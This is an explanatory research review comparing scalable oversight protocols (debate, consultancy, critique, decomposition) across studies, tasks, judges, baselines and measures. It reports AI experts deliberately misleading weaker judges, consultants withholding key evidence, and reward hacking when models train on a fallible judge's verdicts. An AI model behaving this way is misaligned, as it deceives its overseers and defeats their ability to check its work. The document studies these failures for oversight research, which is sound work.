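# Comparing AI oversight protocols on the same tasks, judges and measures

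## What oversight protocols are and why their results are hard to compare

An oversight protocol is a procedure that lets a weaker judge, either a person or another AI model, check the work of a stronger AI. The judge starts from a question or a proposed answer, gets help from the stronger system (the expert model) and then gives a verdict. Research on these procedures is known as scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. The best-known protocol is debate, in which two expert models argue for opposite answers. Others rely on a single adviser, written criticism, or splitting the question into smaller ones.

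The problem comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. When people supply the scores, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF); when another model supplies them, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Both depend on a judge who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if human judges cannot do this, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. Someone who could not have written a long report on economic policy, for example, may well miss an error in it. The judge therefore has to correctly judge work it could not have done, and the most knowledgeable helper available is usually the model being judged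 or a copy of it.

### One question through five protocols

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) contains an example small enough to follow in full. A narrator describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does every job himself, recalls going adventuring with him, and ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The task is to summarise the setting, and the sample answer places the story in a medieval kingdom but leaves out that the kingdom is inside a video game. Suppose the task is instead to choose between two settings, a medieval kingdom or the video game Minecraft, and the judge has not read the story. Of the arguments below, only the critique comes from the paper, and the rest are illustrations.

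In direct answering, the judge reads the question and the two options and picks one, with no expert model involved. This is more a baseline than a protocol, because it measures how well the judge does alone. Without the story, the judge does little better than guessing.

In consultancy, one expert model, the consultant, argues for one answer. It might tell the judge that the story has a king, a people who depend on him and a journey in his company, with a quotation for each. These claims are all true, but they support the wrong answer. In many versions the judge can question the consultant, but a consultant who wants to win has no reason to bring up the last line. How useful consultancy is as a baseline depends heavily on whether the experimenter or the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

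Debate adds a second expert model that argues the other side. Besides the case for the medieval kingdom, the judge now reads that the final line calls the king "Minecraft Steve", and that Steve is the player's character in the game Minecraft. The first debater may reply that this is only a nickname, and the second that nothing else in the text explains it. The exchange continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the judge has read enough. A judge who cannot see the source relies heavily on the debaters' quotations, so the debate platform that Michael and colleagues built marks verbatim quotations. A debater can choose which passage to reveal but cannot forge one.

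With a critique, the judge reads a proposed answer and a list of its flaws. In this example, the proposed answer is the medieval kingdom, and the critique is one sentence: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." Nobody defends the answer, and the critic does not have to argue for a different one.

Decomposition breaks the question into smaller ones. The judge, or a model working for it, asks who the king is (Steve), what the last line calls him (Minecraft Steve), what Minecraft is (a video game), and whether any event takes place outside the game (none does). The judge then combines these answers into the main one, so it only has to check small claims. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), this helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. That is true in this example, but for a question such as how much weight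 an experiment deserves in a safety assessment, experts will disagree about some of the parts.

### Where debate and decomposition came from

Both ideas were introduced in 2018, in papers that share two authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a game between two agents in which one's gain is the other's loss. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent said the most useful true things. The method depends on the claim, which Irving and colleagues present as empirical, that it is harder to lie in such a game than to refute a lie.

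They drew their optimism from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Replace the human by a fast algorithm $H$, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question $q$. If $H$ answers alone, it can settle the problems in the class P. If a model proposes an answer $x$ and $H$ only checks it, the reach extends to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Let an opponent look for the most damaging reply $y$, and the proposer wins when

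$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y),$$

that is, when some answer survives every objection. Each further turn adds another layer, and if the number of turns may grow polynomially too, the game covers PSPACE, a class that contains all the others.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge gets that far. Alice states how many primes there are up to $2^n$ and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob chooses again, and after about $n$ rounds they disagree over a single number, which the judge can test. The judge does some addition and one primality check instead of $2^n$. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, because the results assume perfect play and a judge who never errs on the final step.

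Decomposition began as part of a training scheme. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) wanted to train models for tasks "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person could take in enough to judge the result. In their method, iterated amplification, a human expert divides a question into subquestions, several copies of a model answer them, and the human combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the whole team's answer, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. The experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program took the human's place, so they did not test whether people can break up real questions. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) later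 applied the approach to a realistic task, with a fixed way of dividing each book.

The two proposals are closely related, since the prime-counting debate also splits a question into parts. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in debate, a debater with a side to defend gives the answers and an opponent picks which part to dispute.

### How experiments imitate the problem

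Testing a protocol is difficult when nobody can tell whether an answer is right, because nobody can then score the judge. The usual solution is sandwiching, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers with the model's help but without help from the experts, who only grade the outcome at the end. Most experiments simplify this by using questions with known answers, so no expert has to take part. Many also use a weaker language model as the judge, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* to save money and time. Sandwiching depends on participants being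 less capable than the model. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two groups of five, one participant did far better unaided than the other four and also beat the model. The researchers excluded these two participants from the results, because a judge who does not need the help cannot show whether it works.

Experimenters also have to decide what makes the judge weak. In a hidden-text task, like the Minecraft example above, only the expert models can read the source. In a full-view task, the judge sees everything the experts see but is less able. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call hidden-text tasks a poor proxy for full-view tasks. This is a reasonable objection, because not having read a story is a different problem from reading a proof and being unable to follow it.

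### Why the published numbers do not line up

The experiments that followed the two proposals used different designs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) do not try to fully reconcile the earlier debate results, because the protocols, tasks and judges differ too much for direct comparison. Comparing the designs of a few of the main studies shows how much they differ.

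| Study | Task | Judge | Compared with | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Recognising handwritten digits from a few pixels | An image classifier | The classifier without debate | Classification accuracy |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Finding flaws in summaries | People with the text | The same work without critiques | Number of flaws found |
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Exam questions; reading against the clock | People with a chat assistant | The person alone; the model alone | Accuracy of answers |
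| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Questions on a hidden story | People | Assigned consultancy | Judge accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Nine hidden-text and full-view tasks | Language models | Consultancy; direct answering | Judge accuracy |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Full-view code and logic problems | Language models | Open consultancy | Macro-F1, which weighs verdicts on right and wrong answers equally |

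Two gaps of about ten percentage points can mean different things if they are measured from different baselines. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time by design. The gap would probably have been above thirty points if the study had compared debate with judges working alone, because judges who had not read the story nearly always started close to even odds. Bowman and colleagues' participants, working with a model, beat the model alone by roughly ten points, but that model was answering as accurately as it could. Saunders and colleagues report that people found about 50% more flaws with critiques. That figure doesn't measure whether their verdicts were right, because someone can find more flaws in a summary and still be wrong about whether it is acceptable.

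Protocol names are as unreliable for comparison as the numbers, because the same name can refer to different procedures. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the basic form of "debate" is a solution followed by one critique, with no reply, which other researchers would classify as a critique protocol. Some versions of consultancy let the judge ask questions, but the version used by Elasky and colleagues does not.

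Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the earlier debate experiments do not generalise to other protocols, and propose a common framework instead. For any such framework to support a ranking, it has to hold the following fixed while the protocol changes:

1. The questions, and how much of the source material the judge can see.
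2. The judge, including what it believes beforehand. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, arranged for about half their judges to start from a mistaken general belief about the topic. A panel that already knew most of the answers would flatter any protocol.
3. The expert models and the rule that gives them their sides. A model told to defend an answer it would reject is not the same adviser as one that chose its answer freely.
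4. The budget of text, turns, computation and judging time. Michael and colleagues let a consultant write 1,500 characters a turn against 750 for each debater, so that a round of either gave the judge the same amount to read.
5. The verdict itself. Picking the better of two options is a different task from saying whether one proposed answer is correct, and the second also works for critiques, where there may be no rival answer.
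6. The baseline, which should include the judge alone.
7. The measure of success.
8. Whether the expert models have had training in the protocol or only a prompt describing it.

Few studies hold all eight constant. A study can still be informative if it deliberately varies one and reports the effect, but problems arise when a reader compares the headline figures of two studies that differ on four.

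### Help with a verdict, or a reward for training

The last item on the list reflects the two purposes that protocols can serve. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish checking a model during use, to catch false statements or harmful actions, from training it in a way that makes honesty its best policy. The first purpose applies when a person is deciding whether to accept one model's answer, a situation that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens to consultancy. A judge's error in that situation leads to one wrong decision.

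Training converts the judge's verdict into a numerical reward and uses it to update the model. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, a weaker judge model reads a solution to a mathematics problem and a critique of it, then votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the model that wrote it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25, and both roles are trained on these rewards. Over many repetitions, the model moves towards whatever wins votes. That includes any kind of wrong answer the judge reliably accepts, a problem researchers call reward hacking. A judge who assesses 90% of a model's answers correctly today may do much worse once training has led the model to give mostly the kinds of answers the judge gets wrong.

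The two uses can therefore favour different protocols. For someone who needs an answer now, accepting a bad answer and rejecting a good one may be about equally harmful. In training, accepting a bad answer is worse, as Elasky and colleagues note, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. The protocol also runs at different stages in the two uses. Irving and colleagues intended debate for training, and in their scheme a finished model can simply state its answer, without a debate or a judge.

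Most experiments in the published comparisons measure how much a protocol helps the judge at the time of use, with models that are prompted but not trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues stated in 2024 that this is a proxy, because in theory, debate gives accurate supervision only once training has settled the debaters' behaviour. Julian Michael described the same gap in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He had evidence that supervisors became more accurate, but he wanted a way to train more accurate models.

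## Laying out tasks, judges and protocols in one grid

A comparison of protocols starts with choosing the questions, because they determine what the judge lacks. People who supervise future AI systems may lack information, ability, tools or time. An experimenter has to pick one of these shortages and recreate it on questions with known answers. Whether debate appears to help can depend on that choice.

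### Three ways to make a judge weaker

The easiest way to put the judge at a disadvantage to the expert is to hide a text from the judge. The two can then be the same model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) recommended this design partly because the weaker models of the time followed arguments so poorly that their verdicts were hard to interpret. Hiding the text let the researchers use the best available model as the judge.

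In a full-view task, the judge has to be less able instead. This is closer to the real problem but harder to arrange, because the judge must be too weak to answer the question but strong enough to follow an argument about it. Khan and colleagues first tried this without success. They used GPT-4 debaters and the weaker Claude 2 as judge on MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, and the judge did no better with the debates than alone. With GPT-4 in every role, debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of ten question sets. Their explanation is that a judge with some knowledge of its own can ignore the debate. On GPQA, a set of harder, graduate-level science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to build a persuasive case.

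The remaining option is to withhold a tool from the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues did this in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) with a sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Only the expert models had a simple calculator. The judge could read the whole problem but had to decide whether to believe arithmetic it could not easily check, much like a person reviewing the work of a model that can run code.

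Experimenters have to measure whichever gap they choose, since a model's rank on general benchmarks may not hold for the questions in the experiment. Carro and colleagues tested every judge on the relevant sub-topics before the debates began. They also used the same debater throughout, so any difference in the gap came from the judge.

### Turning a question into a two-answer item

Debate needs two sides, so most experimenters reduce multiple-choice questions to two answers. They keep the correct answer and one wrong answer, give each to a debater and randomise the order in which the judge sees them. They also have to remove questions that no longer make sense with two options, such as those whose answer is "all of the above".

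Selecting the wrong answer is the difficult part. Kenton and colleagues (2024) picked one at random. Khan and colleagues used the one that earlier readers had most often named as the best distractor, the most tempting wrong option. The 2024 post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* used MMLU-Pro questions, which have ten options, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick the most plausible of the nine wrong ones.

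A poor distractor makes a protocol look better than it is. A debater model trained to be honest will also often concede when told to defend an obviously wrong answer. The judge then picks the right answer with no effort, so the result provides no evidence about the protocol. Khan and colleagues had this problem on MMLU and could not prevent it by rewriting their prompts.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence of how much the distractor matters. People chose between two answers after at most 90 seconds with a long story. They were right 70.2% of the time on questions where the wrong option was one that hurried readers had often chosen, and 62.5% of the time on questions where it was the one careful readers had named as the best distractor. Part of this gap may come from the questions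 themselves, and the researchers had no good explanation for it, but it is larger than any effect of debate they found.

Some datasets have no wrong answers, so Kenton and colleagues made them. For GSM8K, a model wrote 32 short programs per problem, and they kept one that produced the known answer and one that did not. For PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles with worked solutions, they took the correct chain of reasoning and negated its statements, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa.

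The two-answer format lets a judge score 50% by guessing. The judge also knows that exactly one answer is right, which a real supervisor would not know. Julian Michael says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that researchers have hardly explored how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that pushes a model in the right direction. Where a program can check any answer, as with code, Elasky and colleagues instead have the judge read one proposed answer and say whether it is correct.

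### Verifying quotations from a hidden text

Hidden-text tasks also need a tool that lets the judge check debaters' claims about the story. Without it, a debater could invent a version in which its answer is right.

In Khan and colleagues' system, the debater marks a passage as a quotation. A program checks whether it exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels it verified or unverified. Khan and colleagues tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues used nearly the same system but asked models for "passages", because models that were asked for "quotes" tended to copy only dialogue.

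This check covers only the wording, and model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. To see how much the system contributed, Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. Judges did worst with arguments only. They did better with quotations only than with both, because free text gave the side defending the wrong answer more room to persuade. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read. Kenton and colleagues conclude that verification may account for more of the judges' accuracy on this task than argument does, and doubt that people supervising very capable AI would have such a tool.

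### From no effect to a large one on the same stories

Most hidden-text experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of reading comprehension questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question writers had read the whole passage, and people under tight time limits could answer only about half of the questions. Many of the passages are old science fiction stories, so a judge is unlikely to know the answers from elsewhere.

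In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to each argue for one answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three excerpts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers who could see the story for only 90 seconds, so the study tested limited time more than a hidden text. On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% when they also had the excerpts. Adding the arguments to the excerpts did not help, and judges were then right 71.7% of the time. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had stopped trusting the arguments and ignored them.

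One possible reason was that the writers never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding counter-arguments by professional writers. They also kept only the top 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and the excerpts, 72.8% when they also saw the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Judges could also abstain, and the arguments still made no significant difference when the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers.

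In 2023, Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their judges never saw the story, most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team, and the judge decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. The researchers compared debate with assigned consultancy. Judges were 84% accurate across 154 debates and 74% accurate across 96 consultancies, a difference that is only just significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4 for consultancies. The two groups were not perfectly comparable, because the researchers added consultancy some months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed in the meantime.

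With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate's advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued alone for the wrong answer, it misled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for skilled human consultants. It also quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters and often repeated itself.

Within a few months, Khan and colleagues had models that argued well enough. Their debaters, based on GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Model judges were right 48% of the time alone, 54% with assigned consultancy and 76% with debate. For human judges, the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%. The human figure of 60% is less certain than the other two because it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, while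 consultancy and debate shared the same 47. A separate batch was needed because a person who has already answered a question cannot judge it afresh.

Better debaters probably explain part of the difference in results across these four studies, but what debate was compared with also changed. Parrish and colleagues compared it with people who already had the story and the best excerpts from it, while in the later studies, judges without a debate had neither. The single-turn study and Khan and colleagues' test of quotations both found that evidence from the text raised accuracy, while the prose around it added nothing or did harm. Elasky and colleagues likewise interpret the weaker results with a visible passage as a sign that some of debate's gains come from retrieving evidence.

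Retrieval alone doesn't explain why debate beat consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters combined, but their judges did worse. The difference is in which lines the judge sees. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and in Khan and colleagues' study the figure was 74%. In a debate, the opponent has every reason to quote that evidence.

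### Nine tasks and four judges

All these results came from one dataset. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate, assigned consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks with four judges, and their study is still the best example of a shared grid. They chose the tasks to vary the judge's disadvantage.

| Type | Task | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY | Questions on long stories |
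| Hidden text | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on short Wikipedia articles |
| Hidden text | GPQA-extractive | Graduate-level science, with an expert's explanation that only the debaters see |
| Full view | GPQA | The same science questions without the explanation |
| Full view | MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects |
| Full view | GSM8KQA | School mathematics, answered with short programs |
| Full view | PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles |
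| Full view | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions |
| Full view, with images | MMMU | College-level questions that include pictures |

The two versions of GPQA contain the same questions, so a difference in results between them comes from the hidden explanation, not the subject. BoolQ is a weaker test because a judge may already know the facts in a Wikipedia article. Kenton and colleagues recommend it mainly as a quick first check.

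Each task supplied 128 questions. The expert model was always Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (roughly equal), and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. In a debate, both sides wrote at the same time for three rounds, and for each turn Gemini chose the most persuasive of four drafts. In consultancy, the judge could ask questions between rounds, and the researchers ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. In direct answering, the judge always answered without the article, and on hidden-text tasks it also answered with the article. The study took about five million model calls, including runs that varied the settings and runs in which an expert model chose its own side.

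The grid lets researchers change one thing at a time. If debate helps GPT-3.5 on hidden texts but not on logic puzzles, the difference cannot come from the judge or the debaters. The grid needs many questions, however. For a judge who is right three quarters of the time, 128 questions leave a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, which is as large as many of the effects in this field. Pooling the five full-view text tasks reduces it to about 3.4 points. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested for significance by type of task. The image results are the least certain, because there is only one image task and only one judge that can see pictures.

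Debate did better than assigned consultancy on every type of task. The evidence is weakest on the image task, because the main text describes consultancy as significantly worse but an appendix lists this as the one comparison without a low p-value. A more demanding test compares debate with the judge answering alone without the article.

| Judge | Hidden text | Full view, text only | Full view, with images |
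|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | Not run |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Not run |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not run |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

On hidden texts, the earlier result held for other datasets and other models, except with the weakest judge. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it read the article itself instead of relying on debate, so a supervisor who can read the source should do so.

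The full-view column is harder to interpret. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters it was judging. That is reasonable, but it leaves two judges, one of which had a small gain. A p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when it is one of several such comparisons. The researchers themselves conclude that debate had a small benefit or none.

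Individual transcripts suggest why. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic puzzles on which even the strongest judge had picked the wrong side after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning. They suspected that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to weigh two opposing arguments. If so, training the judge should help.

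*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* offers some support for this. It compares weak judges fine-tuned (trained further) on 500 debates between copies of GPT-4o with judges fine-tuned on the same 500 questions without the debates. Training on the debates raised accuracy on 1,000 new MMLU-Pro questions from 69.2% to 73.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 73.0% to 79.3% for GPT-4o mini. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 did no better with debates from any of the debaters than the judge trained without debates. The gain is modest and comes from one dataset, but it shows that Kenton and colleagues' full-view results depended on how the judges had been trained as well as on the tasks.

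The models in the 2024 grid are all long out of date, and there is little reason to expect current ones to show the same pattern of wins and losses. The layout is still useful, and anyone can fill it in again with new models, but the same questions may no longer work.

### When a test set wears out

When Pang and colleagues released QuALITY in 2021, their best model answered 55.4% of the questions correctly and people answered 93.5%. By early 2024, GPT-4-Turbo with access to the story scored 92.5% on the questions Khan and colleagues had selected. The expert model in a hidden-text task is supposed to understand the text, but a judge that can recall the story from training already has the information the task is meant to hide. This may happen with QuALITY because its stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that GPT-4 had probably been trained on them. Khan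 and colleagues' judges apparently could not recall the stories, since they scored 48% without the text, about what guessing would produce. Each new judge needs the same check, and a text written after the judge's training is safer than one from the 1950s.

Full-view sets stop being useful sooner, because the judge's unaided accuracy rises until there is little room for a protocol to improve it. Errors in the answer key also account for a larger share of the judge's apparent mistakes as its accuracy rises. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, they can explain at most a tenth of the apparent mistakes of a judge who scores 60%, but as much as four fifths of those of a judge who scores 95%. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available sets for their 2026 study and found most of them either close to solved or unreliably labelled. One of the two they chose was ARC-AGI-2, which consists of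 visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The debaters were much better at these puzzles than their judges. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 28.8%.

In May 2026, ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines, were still among the few hard sets that models had not nearly solved. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and by November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had verified a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score in early 2025 was 8%, and Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools.

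The implications of such scores for an experiment depend on the protocol. Elasky and colleagues' judge assesses answers that the expert model gave, so the experiment needs an expert that is sometimes wrong. On their 120 puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 45 wrong answers. A model that solved 95.8% of them would give only five, and a judge who accepted every answer would be right 95.8% of the time. Measuring how often a judge accepts wrong answers, to within about ten percentage points either way, takes roughly 100 wrong answers. With an expert that good, this would require about 2,400 puzzles. About a quarter of answers on Humanity's Last Exam are still wrong, so it can serve this purpose for now.

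Assigned debate avoids the shortage because the experimenter supplies the wrong answer. But the expert model must then defend an answer it can easily recognize as false, which brings back the problem of debaters conceding. In either case, the judge has to be weak enough to need help. A task set that is too easy for a current judge may still work if the judge is an older model or a human non-expert.

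For these reasons, a test set's reputation for difficulty is a poor basis for choosing it. Before running any protocol, the experimenter should have the expert model and the judge each answer the candidate questions alone. The experimenter should keep the set only if the gap between them is wide and the expert makes enough errors for the planned measure, and should repeat the test whenever either model changes.

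## Choosing the baseline

After choosing the questions, an experimenter has to decide what to compare the protocol with. In Khan and colleagues' study, model judges with debate did 28 percentage points better than judges without help, 22 points better than judges with assigned consultancy, and about 17 points worse than a model that could see the story. Quoting only one of these figures can make debate look like a large success or a clear failure.

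### The judge alone and the judge with the full text

Direct answering, where the judge works alone, is the minimum baseline. If a protocol doesn't beat it, the expert model's help was useless or harmful on those questions, even if the protocol beats its rivals. On the full-view text tasks in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, two of the four judges did worse with debate than alone. For those two, any advantage of debate over consultancy meant only that debate hurt their performance less.

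On a hidden-text task, a protocol can easily beat direct answering, because a judge working alone is close to guessing and almost any genuine quotation will help. Beating that baseline therefore can't show whether the quotations, the second speaker or the rebuttals caused the improvement.

Direct answering is also the wrong baseline when the judge has to assess one proposed answer, because how many puzzles a judge can solve doesn't indicate how often it would recognise a correct solution. Elasky and colleagues therefore added an equivalent of the judge working alone, in which the judge reads the problem and the proposed answer without any arguments.

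For hidden-text tasks, the ceiling is the accuracy of a judge who has the full text. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate closed about 63% of the gap between a model judge without the story and a model with it, and assigned consultancy closed about 13%. The ceiling for people is less certain because the study did not test human judges with the story. Khan and colleagues instead cite the 89% that QuALITY's annotators scored on its hard questions. Human judges came close to that figure with debate, at 88%, but Khan and colleagues expect the real ceiling to be higher because they kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly.

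A protocol that beat the full-text baseline would show that arguments can help even a judge who has all the evidence. Kenton and colleagues say such a result would have been strong evidence for debate, but they did not find one. Full-view tasks withhold no text from the judge, so the nearest equivalent baseline is the expert model's own accuracy.

### Why assigned consultancy is easy to beat

Michael and colleagues introduced assigned consultancy in 2023 as a worst-case version of RLHF. It deliberately produces dishonesty on half of the questions, whereas in ordinary RLHF any dishonesty is a side effect of training, as when a model learns to repeat what the user already believes. The judge also faces even odds, as in a debate, so judge accuracy is directly comparable between the two protocols.

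The drawback of this design is that half the time the judge hears only the wrong side, while a debate judge always hears the right one as well. A judge that believes every consultant scores exactly 50%, and one that believes most of them does little better. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Even if a judge that agrees with 90% of consultants accepts every right argument, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones, so it cannot score above 60%. The 54% that Khan and colleagues report for consultancy therefore largely reflects the judge's tendency to believe whatever it was told.

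Training can partly correct a judge's tendency to agree with the consultant. Arnesen and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before any consultancy training. To make the baseline tougher, they fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts so that it would treat the consultant as equally likely to be right or wrong.

More persuasive consultants also make the baseline easier to beat. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judge accuracy fell when consultants chose their most persuasive draft from a larger set, but rose when debaters became more persuasive. If debate's lead over assigned consultancy grows as models improve, some or all of that growth could therefore come from the baseline getting worse. Kenton and colleagues' main result is that debate beats assigned consultancy, but they acknowledge that this is probably a weak baseline.

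### How the consultant's accuracy decides the ranking

A small calculation shows how much depends on the even split. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time when the consultant argues for the right answer and 20% of the time when it argues for the wrong one. The same judge is right in 75% of debates, whichever answer the expert model would prefer. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer. The judge's accuracy with consultancy is then

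$$0.95q + 0.20(1-q) = 0.20 + 0.75q.$$

| Consultant right | Accept every answer | Judge with consultancy | Judge with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 75% |
| 78% | 78% | 78.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 87.5% | 75% |

Consultancy overtakes debate when $q$ reaches about 0.73. In general, if the judge's accuracy is $r$ with a right consultant, $w$ with a wrong one and $d$ in debate, the two protocols tie at

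$$q^* = \frac{d-w}{r-w}.$$

The judge behaves the same way in every row, but debate wins by 17.5 points when the consultant argues for the right and wrong answers equally often, and loses by 12.5 points when the consultant is right 90% of the time.

The second column shows why consultancy's high score in the last row is misleading. Above $q = 0.8$, accepting every answer unread scores higher than either protocol. With a consultant who is right 90% of the time, the judge gains 2 points by catching some of the errors but loses 4.5 by rejecting correct answers. The resulting score of 87.5% is 2.5 points lower than if the judge had accepted every answer.

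### Letting the expert model choose its side

In *Open consultancy*, a post on the research website Alignment Forum, Fabien Roger (2024) argued that debate researchers should replace assigned consultancy with a version in which the expert model picks its own answer. In his proposed training method, the model chooses and justifies an answer, and its reward is the judge's estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. After training, the model's choice is the final answer, and the judge is no longer involved.

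Roger intended open consultancy to work even for a model that would prefer to deceive. Let $c_T$ be how convincing the best case for the true answer is to the judge, and $c_F$ the same for the false answer. If the model knows both numbers and training has taught it to maximise its reward, it will argue for the truth whenever $c_T > c_F$. Debate depends on much the same condition, but Roger thinks open consultancy can sometimes do better, and gives several simplified examples.

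In one example, the true answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions vary so much that debate scores only about 50%. A trained consultant cannot predict this variation, so its best choice is always the side that is more convincing on average. That side is the true answer, so the consultant gets every question right. Roger calls some of the assumptions unrealistic, including that reading two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. Another example is a long calculation whose result nobody can predict. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation openly, because half the time it will support the opponent. An open consultant can finish it before choosing a side.

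Roger gave a 70% chance that trained open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. The later experiments with open consultancy by Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and others used an easier version without the training, so they do not test this prediction.

### The same transcripts with the opposite ranking

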